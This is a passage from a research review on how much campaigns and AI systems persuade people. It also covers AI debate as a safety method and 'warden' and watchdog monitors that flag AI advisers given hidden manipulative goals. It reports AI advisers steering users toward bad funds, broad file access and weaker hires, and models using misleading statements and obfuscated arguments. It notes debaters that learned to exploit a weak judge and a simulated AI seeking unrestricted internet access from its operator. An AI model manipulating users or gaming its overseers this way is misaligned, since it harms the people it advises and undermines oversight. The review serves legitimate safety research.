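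| Office | Average Democratic ads | Average Republican ads | Shift per 100-ad lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 1,596 | 1,182 | 0.02 |
| Senate | 1,541 | 1,445 | 0.04 |
| Governor | 1,592 | 1,674 | 0.06 |
| House | 375 | 316 | 0.08 |
| State attorney general | 264 | 271 | 0.19 |
| State treasurer | 86 | 76 | 0.35 |

In a race for governor, the average amount of Democratic advertising would by itself gain about 0.9 points, and so would the average amount of Republican advertising. Together, their net effect is about a twentieth of a point. Each side's advertisements therefore seem to work but largely offset the other's, because the two sides buy nearly the same amount. If one candidate had no money for advertising, the other's advertisements would gain almost a point.

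That calculation assumes that the thousandth advertisement has as much effect as the first. Sides and colleagues found little sign of diminishing returns except at very high volumes, where the two sides typically match each other. This seems at odds with the 2007 framing experiments, in which reading an argument twice in a sitting added little. The results may differ because extra broadcasts often reach new viewers, or reach the same viewers after the effect of the last one has faded.

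The method also assumes part of its result, because it counts only the difference between the two sides. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, estimated the effect of each side's advertising separately for the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012, using viewing data on how many advertisements people saw. A candidate's own advertisements tended to raise his support, and his rival's tended to lower it. Some of the separate estimates are small and statistically uncertain, but the overall pattern fits the assumption behind subtracting one side's advertising from the other's.

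In those elections, seeing about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than the other changed the gap between them by about half a percentage point, or roughly a quarter of a point in vote share. Sides and colleagues found nearly the same effect for a lead of similar size. In the two months before the 2008 election, the average adult saw about 45 advertisements for Barack Obama and 30 for John McCain. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate that all this advertising affected about 2.2 million voting decisions. Cutting Obama's total to McCain's level would have narrowed his lead by a little over half a million votes, far too few to change the winner.

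Smaller shifts can matter when a race is very close. Gordon and Hartmann (2013) estimated that three states would have voted for the other party in 2000 if neither side had advertised. Even campaigns of similar size don't cancel out each other's effects exactly in every state.

The television results are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the zero effect in the field experiments. Sides and colleagues found that summer advertisements had no effect on the vote, while those in September and October had effects of about the same size. But an effect of a quarter of a point is well below what most of the field experiments could detect, and Kalla and Broockman regarded the evidence on television as thin. Both sets of results can be right if late persuasion in a general election has a very small effect per voter and campaigns reach a very large number of voters.

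The researchers disagree about how television advertising changes election results. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that it changes who votes. Ten more advertisements per person for the Democratic side raised turnout among registered Democrats, relative to Republicans, by roughly 0.4 to 1.2 points, enough to explain most of the effect on votes. Sides and colleagues found no such relationship in their boundary counties. They also point out that a change in who votes should help a party's candidates for every office about equally, whereas an advertisement for state treasurer has nearly twenty times the effect of one for president. The evidence from Sides and colleagues seems stronger for lower offices, and turnout may still explain part of the presidential effect.

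A digital advertising experiment also suggests that any effect on turnout is small. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal et al., 2023) studied an eight-month, $8.9 million programme against Donald Trump in the 2020 election. Overall turnout did not detectably change, but it rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. Persuasion experiments that measure only opinions would miss such an effect.

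### What voters already know

A general election usually combines party labels with weeks of heavy news coverage, so it is hard to tell which of them blocks persuasion. *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) separates these explanations using the 2020 election, in which Biden and Trump both had a party label but voters knew much more about Trump. Messages about the two men should have had similar effects if party loyalty was the main obstacle, but messages about Biden should have had larger effects if the obstacle was that voters already knew most of what the messages said.

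Four survey experiments tested 291 messages on 113,742 participants. Participants saw messages for or against Biden, messages for or against Trump, or no message. Kalla described the results to Grossmann (2022) in *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*. Messages about Biden moved the vote margin by about 4 points, whether they praised or attacked him, while messages about Trump moved it by about 1.5. Pro-Biden messages won over some Republicans, including strong ones. Specific messages, such as a description of how Biden responded to Ebola as vice president, were more persuasive than vague ones.

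These results suggest that knowledge accounts for a good part of the resistance usually credited to party loyalty. They also partly explain how party labels work, since a label tells voters a lot about a candidate. But the experiments covered one election and two unusual candidates, and participants answered immediately after reading. Kalla told Grossmann that the effect sizes shouldn't be taken as forecasts of effects in the field, and that the difference between the two candidates was the result that mattered.

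Campaigns' own tests found similarly modest effects. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. In races below the presidency, the average advertisement moved the vote by 2.3 points in 2018 and 1.2 points in 2020. In the 2020 presidential race, it moved the vote by 0.8 points. These effects were again measured just after people had watched one side's advertisement, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects outside the survey.

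The chatbots that Lin and colleagues tested in the 2024 American election moved votes by 1.4 to 2.1 points from participants' earlier answers. That is more than the average presidential advertisement, but far less than chatbots achieved on British policy issues. Conversational AI, like advertising, apparently has less effect in a well-known contest between two parties. This may not apply equally to every national election, since the shifts were larger in Canada and Poland, where voters also had party labels. Mark Carney, one of the two Canadian leaders in the experiment, had been prime minister for only a few weeks before the vote. Voters may have had more to learn about him than about Trump, though the experiment can't confirm this.

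### A presidential race or an obscure ballot measure

Election campaigns change few votes when people already know the subject, when party labels guide them and when the decision is near. The net effect is also small when rival campaigns have matched budgets, but only while both sides keep spending. Even after the campaigns end, voters keep at least some of what they learned.

How reassuring this is depends on what a manipulative AI would try to influence. Many of the outcomes that governments fear most resemble a presidential race. A foreign state that wants to change a national election faces voters with firm party loyalties, saturated news coverage and two campaigns that spend heavily. Public debates about war or immigration have much the same features. High stakes also tend to attract opponents, since those who would lose have reason to spend money on replying. On the American evidence,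 a persuader in such a contest should expect a shift of a point or two at most, and often much less.

Many consequential decisions get far less attention, including the technical standards and procurement rules on which parties have taken no side. The television results suggest how much this could matter. An advertising lead of a given size had almost twenty times as much effect in a race for state treasurer as in a presidential race. In surveys, 15% of Americans could not place presidential candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, compared with 47% for House candidates.

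A political party has to fight the elections on the calendar, while a manipulator can look for a question that few people follow and an audience that nobody else is addressing. An average over all decisions would therefore understate the risk. It would be more useful to assess the least contested decision where manipulation could still do serious harm, which is more like an obscure ballot measure than a major election.

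Voters are a poor comparison for officials. A regulator who handles a licence application usually knows far more about it than a voter knows about a candidate for treasurer, and the evidence from 2020 suggests that such knowledge makes persuasion harder. She may also have a duty to hear objections and will have to defend her decision, so she has much more reason to check what she is told than a single voter has to check a canvasser's claims. No campaign experiment has tested persuasion on someone in her position, so it isn't clear how much these advantages protect her, especially when a question falls outside her expertise.

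A dull standard can also become a public controversy partway through, once a journalist or a rival company notices it, and the early persuader's gains may then fade, as they did in Ohio and Texas. But this takes time. Opponents of a ballot measure have a chance to organise because its date is public, whereas an official may sign off a contract before anyone outside the office knows about the decision.

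## When AI systems argue against each other

The opponents in these elections were human campaigns, which need weeks to organise and money to run. An AI opponent could reply within seconds on almost any subject, including a contract that no journalist is following. If two equally capable models argued in front of the same person, their effects might offset each other. Or the model arguing for the truth might be more persuasive, in which case opposition would protect people better than subtracting one effect from the other suggests.

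No published experiment appears to have had two AIs campaign to the same voters for rival candidates or policies and measured the net shift against a control group. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), a Japanese experiment with 480 participants, used a similar format. One AI encouraged people to take up an activity, while a second AI in the same chat had instructions to counter the first AI's last remark. But the second AI played a fellow listener who might be persuaded, so the experiment is more about conformity than competition.

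Better evidence comes from safety research on AI debate, which measures whether people reach the right answer rather than which way their opinions move.

### Two debaters and a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. A judge who can't check a long technical argument may still notice when one debater has exposed a mistake and the other has no reply. The proposal rests on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

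Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model advises the judge and argues for the wrong answer half the time. Both use questions with known correct answers, but debate adds an opponent. The difference in judges' accuracy therefore measures the opponent's effect, at least when the opponent is equally capable, has equal time and is always present.

Early results on AI debate depended on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). In 2024, Khan and colleagues let debaters read a source text that they hid from the judge. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer correctly, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that without such hidden information, debate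 did not consistently beat judges answering on their own. A debater who has the text can show that it doesn't contain what the other side claims, whereas without it the judge has to compare two plausible stories.

### Two AI systems and a human judge

The clearest numbers on human judges come from Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them whether certain claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. The judges answered once, went through three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single copy, and then answered again. They could question the models, which had scientific sources to cite.

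Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debate sessions, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions with a single adviser. If the two debaters had exactly offset each other, accuracy would not have changed, so the debates gave the true side a net gain of about seven points.

These averages obscure much of the opponent's effect, because the lone adviser was right half the time and often agreed with the judge. Rearranging the published figures shows how often judges dropped their first answer when an AI argued against it.

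| Judge's first answer | Dropped it after a lone adviser argued against it | Dropped it after hearing two opposing debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 51% | 15% |
| Wrong | 75% | 45% |

When GPT-4o argued alone for a false answer, it talked half of the judges out of the right one. When another copy argued back, the share fell to about one in seven. The opponent cut the dishonest persuader's success by 70% and the honest persuader's by about 40%. The truth advantage, the extra success a persuader has when arguing for a true claim rather than a false one, grew from 24 to 30 percentage points.

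The conditions of this contest favored the truth, because both debaters had relevant scientific papers and experts had already checked the answer to every claim. The percentages come from only 68 judges, who each completed several sessions. The table also shows that anyone who knew which adviser was honest would do better to hear only that adviser, since more than half of the mistaken judges stayed mistaken when the advisers opposed each other.

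Debate also made the judges' confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the actual outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate. After one-sided advice from a lone adviser they scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

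Carro and colleagues tested a harder case in 2026, with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and no source texts. The debates covered little-known technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for roughly half the judges to begin with a mistaken general belief, and each person judged a single debate. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after hearing from a lone adviser.

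The debate group's accuracy rose 16 points, but it started below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. It finished about nine points ahead of the other group and not far above chance. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a related question about the same technology, to see whether the correction carried over. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as a transfer, but the change was far from statistically significant.

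Combining several people's judgments by weighted voting helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weaker AI judges did not reliably benefit from debate. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. People who ask an AI model to weigh two opposing cases can't assume that debate will improve its judgment as it might improve their own.

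### An advantage for truth, or for what the model already holds

A model arguing for the true answer is usually also arguing for the answer it would give if asked neutrally. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) separated the truth of an answer from the model's own position by using questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question five times, then reworded it, and kept only the 145 questions on which every model's position held steady. The models then debated each other.

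Models won more often when they argued for the position they already held. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments written by the same model, it rated those that went against that model's own position as clearer and more relevant.

The judge in these debates was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the result doesn't show that humans would respond the same way. Models learn from similar text and may share opinions, so Haiku may have favored positions it also held, regardless of how the debaters argued. When the debaters took turns, it also favored whichever spoke second, just as the last speaker had the advantage in some older experiments on people.

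If the finding carries over to human listeners, a lying model would be at a slight disadvantage against an honest opponent. But that disadvantage would not apply to a model that a developer had trained to hold a false view, or to one that had learned a widespread mistake from its training data.

### Advice that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether truth helps a persuader when nobody argues back. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was always an AI (GPT-4.5) in three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

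Over the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record of arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback. Jones and colleagues counted the adviser as successful if the participant finally chose its answer, and they measured the truth advantage by comparing its success when arguing for true and false answers.

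The adviser's hardest task was the fifth question of the third experiment. This was the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the adviser had to argue for a false answer. The table shows how often it succeeded among the roughly 200 students who talked with it.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Participants learned the correct answers | Participants received no feedback |
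|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Participants sometimes resisted the false advice as they heard it, but that didn't make them more doubtful on the next question. In the second experiment, where participants were less sure of their own answers, the consistently wrong adviser persuaded 89% of them.

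Feedback made people much more careful with the adviser that had always been wrong, but also more willing to believe the one that had always been right, just when it began to lie. A manipulator could exploit this by giving honest advice until an important decision came up. Each group had only about 50 people, and the participants were students with no financial stake in their answers, but feedback had the same effect on trust in the other experiments.

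In the first experiment, the truth gave the adviser no advantage. It succeeded in 76% of the final conversations when it argued for the truth and in 82% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the adviser's record could not distort the comparison, it succeeded 81% of the time when it argued for true answers and 71% when it argued for false ones.

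That ten-point gap depended on how confident people were. The researchers' model estimates the truth advantage at about 1 point for someone who is 50% sure and 17 points for someone who is 90% sure. Almost all of the gap came from people who were confidently right and kept their answer. Confidence alone is a poor defence, since 45% of the answers participants had given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People mostly consult an AI about things they are unsure of, where the truth advantage almost disappears.

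The truth advantage also depended on conversation. When the adviser stated an answer without arguing for it, people were about as likely to accept a false one as a true one. Having to defend a position presumably exposes some of its weaknesses. GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up when it had to defend a falsehood. Across the experiments, AI advisers abandoned their position in 8% of conversations in which they argued for a false answer, and in only one of 1,467 in which they argued for a true one. Without those conversations, the pooled truth advantage fell just short of statistical significance.

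In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations. It succeeded in 78% of its final conversations when arguing for the truth and 63% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. GPT-5 was more persuasive than people in both cases, but by a much wider margin when arguing for a falsehood. Its truth advantage, the gap between its two success rates, was smaller than that of the human advisers. This difference was not statistically significant, though Jones and colleagues note that Khan's group found a similar pattern in 2024, when more capable lone advisers had a weaker truth advantage. People seem to be bad at arguing for what they believe to be false, and a capable model has less of this difficulty.

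More persuasive models gave less reliable advice when they advised alone, but they made the judge more accurate in Khan's debates. That improvement depended on an equally persuasive opponent. The experiments also differ in many other ways.

### Attacking the messenger

An opponent who can't refute a persuader can try to discredit it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this on 2,144 Americans in the experiment on economic misconceptions mentioned earlier. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

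Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen and another read a general notice that AI systems can be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth read the same warning along with accurate information about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

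Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw a blank screen and by 0.86 points among those who saw the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The shorter partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% without a warning to 22.1% with the strongest one. The general notice about bias had no detectable effect, so a standard disclaimer at the top of a chat window would probably do little.

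People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, although DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that a warning might lead people to write less or dismiss the arguments. The warning seems to have given people a reason to produce their own counter-arguments.

Because ChatGPT was arguing for the expert consensus, the warning left more people with a mistaken belief. Nobody tested the same warning on a dishonest model, but there is no obvious reason it would weaken that model's influence more, since it concerned partisanship and not accuracy. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback on an adviser's accuracy did separate advisers that had been right from those that had been wrong. Such feedback is harder to provide than an accusation of partisanship, because it requires someone who knows the answer.

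If an honest model and a dishonest one each move opinion by 10 points in opposite directions, their effects cancel out. If a partisan warning of this strength applies only to the honest model, that model's effect falls to 7.2 points, and the warning alone has shifted opinion 2.8 points toward the dishonest side. If the warning applies equally to both, their effects still cancel out, but people become more suspicious of each. The strongest warning also slightly reduced participants' general trust in AI chatbots and made them less willing to have an AI challenge their opinions again. A campaign to discredit one AI persuader could therefore make people less willing to listen to another AI that rebuts it.

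### Persuasion that favors the truth

Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), uses the term "asymmetric persuasion" for the more hopeful possibility that AI's ability to persuade people of true things grows faster than its ability to persuade them of anything. Contests between equally capable models would then favour the truth, and false persuasion would become harder to sustain as AI improves. Finnveden cites an early safety test in which models seemed considerably better at persuading people of true things.

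Finnveden doesn't expect the asymmetry to grow by itself. A developer can measure at once whether a listener has changed her mind, but finding out whether her new belief is true takes more work and sometimes years. Ordinary training for persuasiveness therefore tends to improve persuasion in general, which fits the loss of accuracy in the most persuasive British models. He suggests developing methods that break an AI's argument into steps small enough for a person to spot-check, so that people could distrust whatever an AI merely asserts and still accept what it can back up. He also wants experiments on which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth and which mislead them. He proposes one check that an outside evaluator could easily run. People should be better at answering questions on related topics after talking with an AI about a subject, and if they are consistently worse, the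 AI may be misleading them.

Debate is one way to build such an asymmetry, because it rewards a model for finding the flaw in the other's case. It is less clear whether debate would work against a determined manipulator. In the human-judge studies, the debaters mostly had to defend a false statement. A manipulator can choose which claims to make, and will often prefer a misleading selection of true ones. The supporter of the swimming pool might accurately quote the running costs of the three cheapest pools in the country. A fact-checker would find no error, and an opponent could answer her only by knowing about the other pools.

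Such selection is hard to identify. When Jones and colleagues had two researchers label the tactics in the conversations, the two agreed less about misleading statements than about any other tactic (a kappa of 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). An opponent who accuses a model of being misleading may therefore have trouble convincing a listener. GPT-5 used misleading statements in 84% of the conversations in which it argued for a falsehood, though almost always alongside outright false ones.

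Many important claims also can't be checked when the decision is made. The debate researchers could look up the right answer to every factual question they asked, but an official judging whether a contractor will finish on time or a foreign government will keep a promise has nothing to look up, and neither do the debaters. This resembles the situation in which Kenton's group found no consistent benefit from debate. A later study by Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can, so a debate between two models that are both guessing will provide little information.

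The judge may also be unable to follow an argument that the debaters understand. A dishonest debater can build a long chain of plausible steps that contains an error, and the honest debater may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to identify the faulty step. Debate researchers call these obfuscated arguments and have designed more elaborate rules to limit them. Training can make the problem worse. When Wells and colleagues trained debaters against a weaker AI judge in 2026, the judge became more accurate on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit its mistakes.

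The evidence from elections suggested that people who know a subject are harder to persuade. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, however, participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, probability or logic answered more questions correctly at first but were no better at resisting the adviser. Those who enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat more resistant. The participants were mostly undergraduates rating themselves, so a regulator with twenty years' experience might do better. But an official who knows her field and is too busy to work through the argument may be easier to persuade than her qualifications suggest.

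## AI defenders that advise the person being persuaded

An official who is too busy to work through an AI's argument could have a second AI read the conversation and advise her. This defender model advises only her and can stay silent when it finds nothing wrong, whereas an opponent in a debate has to argue for a side. In 2026 several research groups tested whether such help changes what people decide or believe.

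### The warden experiment

In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), a second model called a "warden" advises the user during a conversation with an AI adviser. After each of the adviser's messages, the warden reads the conversation so far and either sends the user a private note or does nothing. Each note rates the risk as medium or high and gives a short warning with one suggested action. The warden cannot see the adviser's private reasoning or block its messages, and the user can ignore the notes. The warden was an ordinary commercial model with written instructions and no special training.

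The researchers recruited 120 people through Prolific and gave each of them four decisions to discuss with an AI adviser. Two advisers were honest and two had a hidden goal. One group had a warden in every conversation and the other had none. The dishonest adviser was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was an older, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted a dishonest adviser as successful if the participant's final decision matched its hidden goal.

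Dishonest advisers succeeded in 65.4% of conversations without a warden and 30.4% with one. The table shows how the drop varied between decisions.

| Decision | What the dishonest adviser wanted | Fall in its success with a warden (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of three funds to invest in | A worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 |
| What a coding assistant may open | Access to the user's whole home directory | 39 |
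| Which strategy to pitch to a board | The bold plan, despite a likely worse payoff | 38 |
| Which of two candidates to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 |

The hiring result was not statistically significant. Each scenario had only about 30 dishonest conversations with a warden and 30 without, so the experiment cannot show whether hiring decisions are harder to protect. If they are, the reason may be that anyone can work out a fund's expected return from the stated odds, whereas choosing between candidates means weighing strengths against weaknesses. Honest consultants do that too, and the warden often mistook it for steering.

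Nobody made these decisions without an AI, so the 65.4% is not a persuasive effect in the sense used for the one-sided tests. Someone picking a fund at random would choose the dishonest adviser's favorite a third of the time. The 35-point fall is a fair measure of what the warden added, but some of the remaining 30.4% would probably have made the same choice on their own.

Wardens also made honest advisers less successful, by 8.6 points on average. In the investment scenario, the warden reinforced some participants' existing worry about the worst case and described the honest adviser's interest in expected returns as possible manipulation. When a coding assistant had a good reason to ask for a folder, participants with a warden were less willing to open it, but they usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the one file the assistant needed. In the board scenario, the warden moved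 people towards the better choice even when the adviser was honest.

A warden seems to be more selective than a debate opponent. When two copies of GPT-4o argued about COVID-19 claims, the second copy cut a dishonest persuader's success by 36 points and an honest one's by 30. A warden cut them by 35 and 8.6 points. The tasks were very different, but unlike a debater, a warden doesn't have to oppose good advice.

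Whether that trade is worth making depends on how often advisers are dishonest. Half of them were in the experiment. If wrong decisions are equally harmful in either case, the warden prevents as many wrong decisions as it causes when about one adviser in five is dishonest (35 × 0.2 ≈ 8.6 × 0.8). If a successful manipulation does ten times as much harm as a rejected piece of good advice, about one in 40 is enough. By this estimate, a warden would be worth having for an official who controls a large contract, even if manipulation were rare, but could easily do more harm than good if it watched every casual chat.

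### Simulated users

Wachowiak and colleagues then replaced the human participants with language models, which let them run 16,212 conversations across 14 scenarios. In one of the new scenarios, an AI confined to a test environment asks its safety operator for unrestricted internet access. They used seven model families. In the main comparison, each family's strongest model played the adviser and its weakest played the user.

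Dishonest advisers reached their goal in 34.7% of these conversations without a warden and 12.3% with one. Honest advisers' success rate also fell by 14.8 percentage points with a warden, so about two in five advisers would have to be dishonest for the simulated warden's benefit to equal its harm.

The simulations also varied the warden's strength. Dishonest advisers succeeded 13.5% of the time against a weak warden, 12.8% against a medium-strength one and 10.8% against a strong one. The weak warden was the same model as the simulated user, and the strong warden was the same model as the adviser. The difference between weak and strong was statistically significant but small compared with the 21-point improvement from having even a weak warden.

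A second copy of the user's own model can protect the user. Part of the benefit may come from having a model whose only job is to look for trouble, since telling the simulated user to be sceptical also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better. The explanation in the warden's notes mattered a great deal. When the researchers limited the warden to a fixed risk notice with no reasons, dishonest advisers succeeded 23 points more often than when it could write full messages.

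These results may not carry over to people. When the researchers repeated the four human scenarios with simulated users, any one model tended to make the same decision on nearly every run, so it could not reproduce the variety among 120 people. Averaging over several models brought the results closer to the human ones, but large differences remained. The simulated users gave in to dishonest advisers less often than people did and followed the warden's advice extremely closely, whereas people often went against it. The warden had a similar effect on both groups only in the investment scenario.

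The simulations therefore probably overstate how much a warden protects users. They may also make weak wardens look more effective than they would be with people. A simulated user who acts on almost any sensible warning doesn't need a very convincing one, but a person who is inclined to believe the adviser might. The experiment with people tested only one warden, so it can't show how much the warden's ability matters. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend using the simulations to compare designs, not to estimate how easily people are manipulated.

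### Labels and pop-up warnings

A defender can point out the manipulative parts of a conversation rather than give advice. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask an AI for advice on an everyday topic. The AI had a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging people towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. After the AI's third reply, one group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged every manipulative reply, and participants could open a tag to see the manipulative passage, how it might work on them and the hidden incentive behind it. The other group saw an ordinary chat window.

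On a 100-point scale, participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points from their earlier answers towards the AI's goal without the labels and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. Participants chose among the topics they had rated lowest, and very low ratings tend to rise when people answer again, so some of the movement in both groups may have happened without the AI. That would not explain the 12-point gap between the groups.

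The labels depended on information that no real defender would have. Before each reply, the AI wrote down which tactic and incentive it was about to use, and the interface read the labels from that plan. Smith and colleagues also had a separate model infer the labels from the conversation alone. It agreed with human annotators barely more often than chance (kappa between 0.01 and 0.11), and the two annotators agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49). Labelling might achieve the 78% reduction if a defender could reliably identify tactics and incentives from the conversation.

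Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested warnings from a model that read only the conversation. They asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten fixed points, for example by describing a hotel more warmly than the cheaper, better-rated one next to it. For some participants, an animated dog barked when the monitoring model detected manipulation, and a short prompt invited them to reflect.

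Participants with no protection accepted 71.7% of the steered suggestions. Those who could dismiss the warning and carry on accepted 53.7%. A third group, which had to write a reply to each warning before continuing, accepted 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the others. Two more groups read about manipulative techniques before they started, a form of inoculation, with no significant effect. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment would have missed anything but a large effect, so it is weak evidence against such briefings.

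The successful warnings did not make people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative message, and people who received warnings reported no greater awareness than those who did not. In the labelling experiment, by contrast, participants with labels rated the AI as much less ethical and reliable, while their intention to act on its advice fell by less. Asking users whether they noticed manipulation is therefore a poor test of whether a defence protected their decisions.

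The two experiments also suggest why detection failed in one and was good enough in the other. Poonsiriwong and colleagues scripted their chatbot to manipulate in five defined ways, and their hand-checks of a sample of messages matched the script more than nine times in ten. Smith and colleagues deliberately made their AI so subtle that people disagreed about what it was doing. The warden had an easier task than either monitor because it only had to recognise that something was wrong and explain why, not choose from a list of tactics.

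### Rewriting the message or answering it afterwards

A defender could also act before a message reaches the reader. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model looks for persuasion techniques in a text and another rewrites the text without them, keeping the information. The researchers evaluated the system without readers, using automated measures of qualities such as emotion, sentiment and moral language, which can't show whether the rewritten text would persuade anyone less.

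Detection was uneven here too. The models reliably recognised appeals to authority or fear, but several scored below 0.20 (where 1 is perfect) at recognising distraction or attacks on someone's reputation. Rewriting also takes more control from the reader than a warden does. A user who disagrees with a warden can ignore it, but a reader who sees only the cleaned-up text cannot tell whether the rewriting model removed a legitimate point.

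Counterspeech is a public reply to a harmful post, meant to get its author or other readers to reconsider. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had versions of an older open model reply to 128 toxic Reddit comments about American politics. Crowdworkers rated replies that drew on both the conversation and the commenter's earlier posts as more persuasive than generic ones, but several other kinds of tailoring lowered their ratings.

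These ratings are guesses about how somebody else would react. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bär's group that measured what people who had posted hateful content did next. AI replies tailored to the post could increase toxicity, while a generic warning reduced later hateful posting. A reply that impresses onlookers may only annoy the person it addresses. Such counterspeech also aims mainly at civility, so it offers little help to someone whom a polite chatbot has misled.

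The evidence is much better for AI dialogues that correct a belief after it has formed. In 2024, Costello's group reported that conversations with a chatbot substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports the same finding in two new experiments with 2,193 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A model condensed this into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

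In the first experiment, which used GPT-4, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6. In the second, with GPT-5.2, it fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a drop of 1.4 points among people who chatted with the AI about something unrelated. The first experiment also removed or changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
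| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only removing the facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's reasons reduced belief by 11.8 points. After subtracting the control group's change, this was about four fifths of the effect of a full dialogue. Defenders may therefore not need to hide their purpose or hold someone's attention for long. The effect was larger among people who trusted AI more, but it was still about 10.7 points among those with low trust.

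Telling people about the AI's purpose seems to reduce its persuasiveness less than accusing it of partisan bias, which cut ChatGPT's persuasion by 28% in the experiment on economic misconceptions. But the first disclosure experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, and a 28% cut there would have been about three points. Disclosure could have had a similar effect that the researchers missed.

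Most people who believed the conspiracy theory still believed it after being corrected. Even after talking with GPT-5.2, only 23% of those who had started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it. These tests were also one-sided, because nobody defended the conspiracy theory, and the persuader was right.

Debunking also depends on knowing what the false belief is and having evidence against it. The participants told the AI what they believed and why, and there is a lot of public evidence against many popular conspiracy theories. But if a chatbot misleads a resident about a contractor, she may not know that her belief is false, and the facts that would correct it may be in someone's private files.

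### When people already trust the persuader

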